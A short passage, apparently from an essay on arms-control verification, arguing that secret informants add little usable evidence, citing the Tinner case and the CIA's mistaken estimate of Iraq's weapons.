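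Secret informants would add little to that store. In the Tinner case, neither the US nor the Swiss government wanted the court to see the evidence of the family's cooperation. A state accused on the word of such an informant would learn only that a rival's intelligence service believed it had cheated. After the CIA's mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, other governments would have reason to want more evidence than that.
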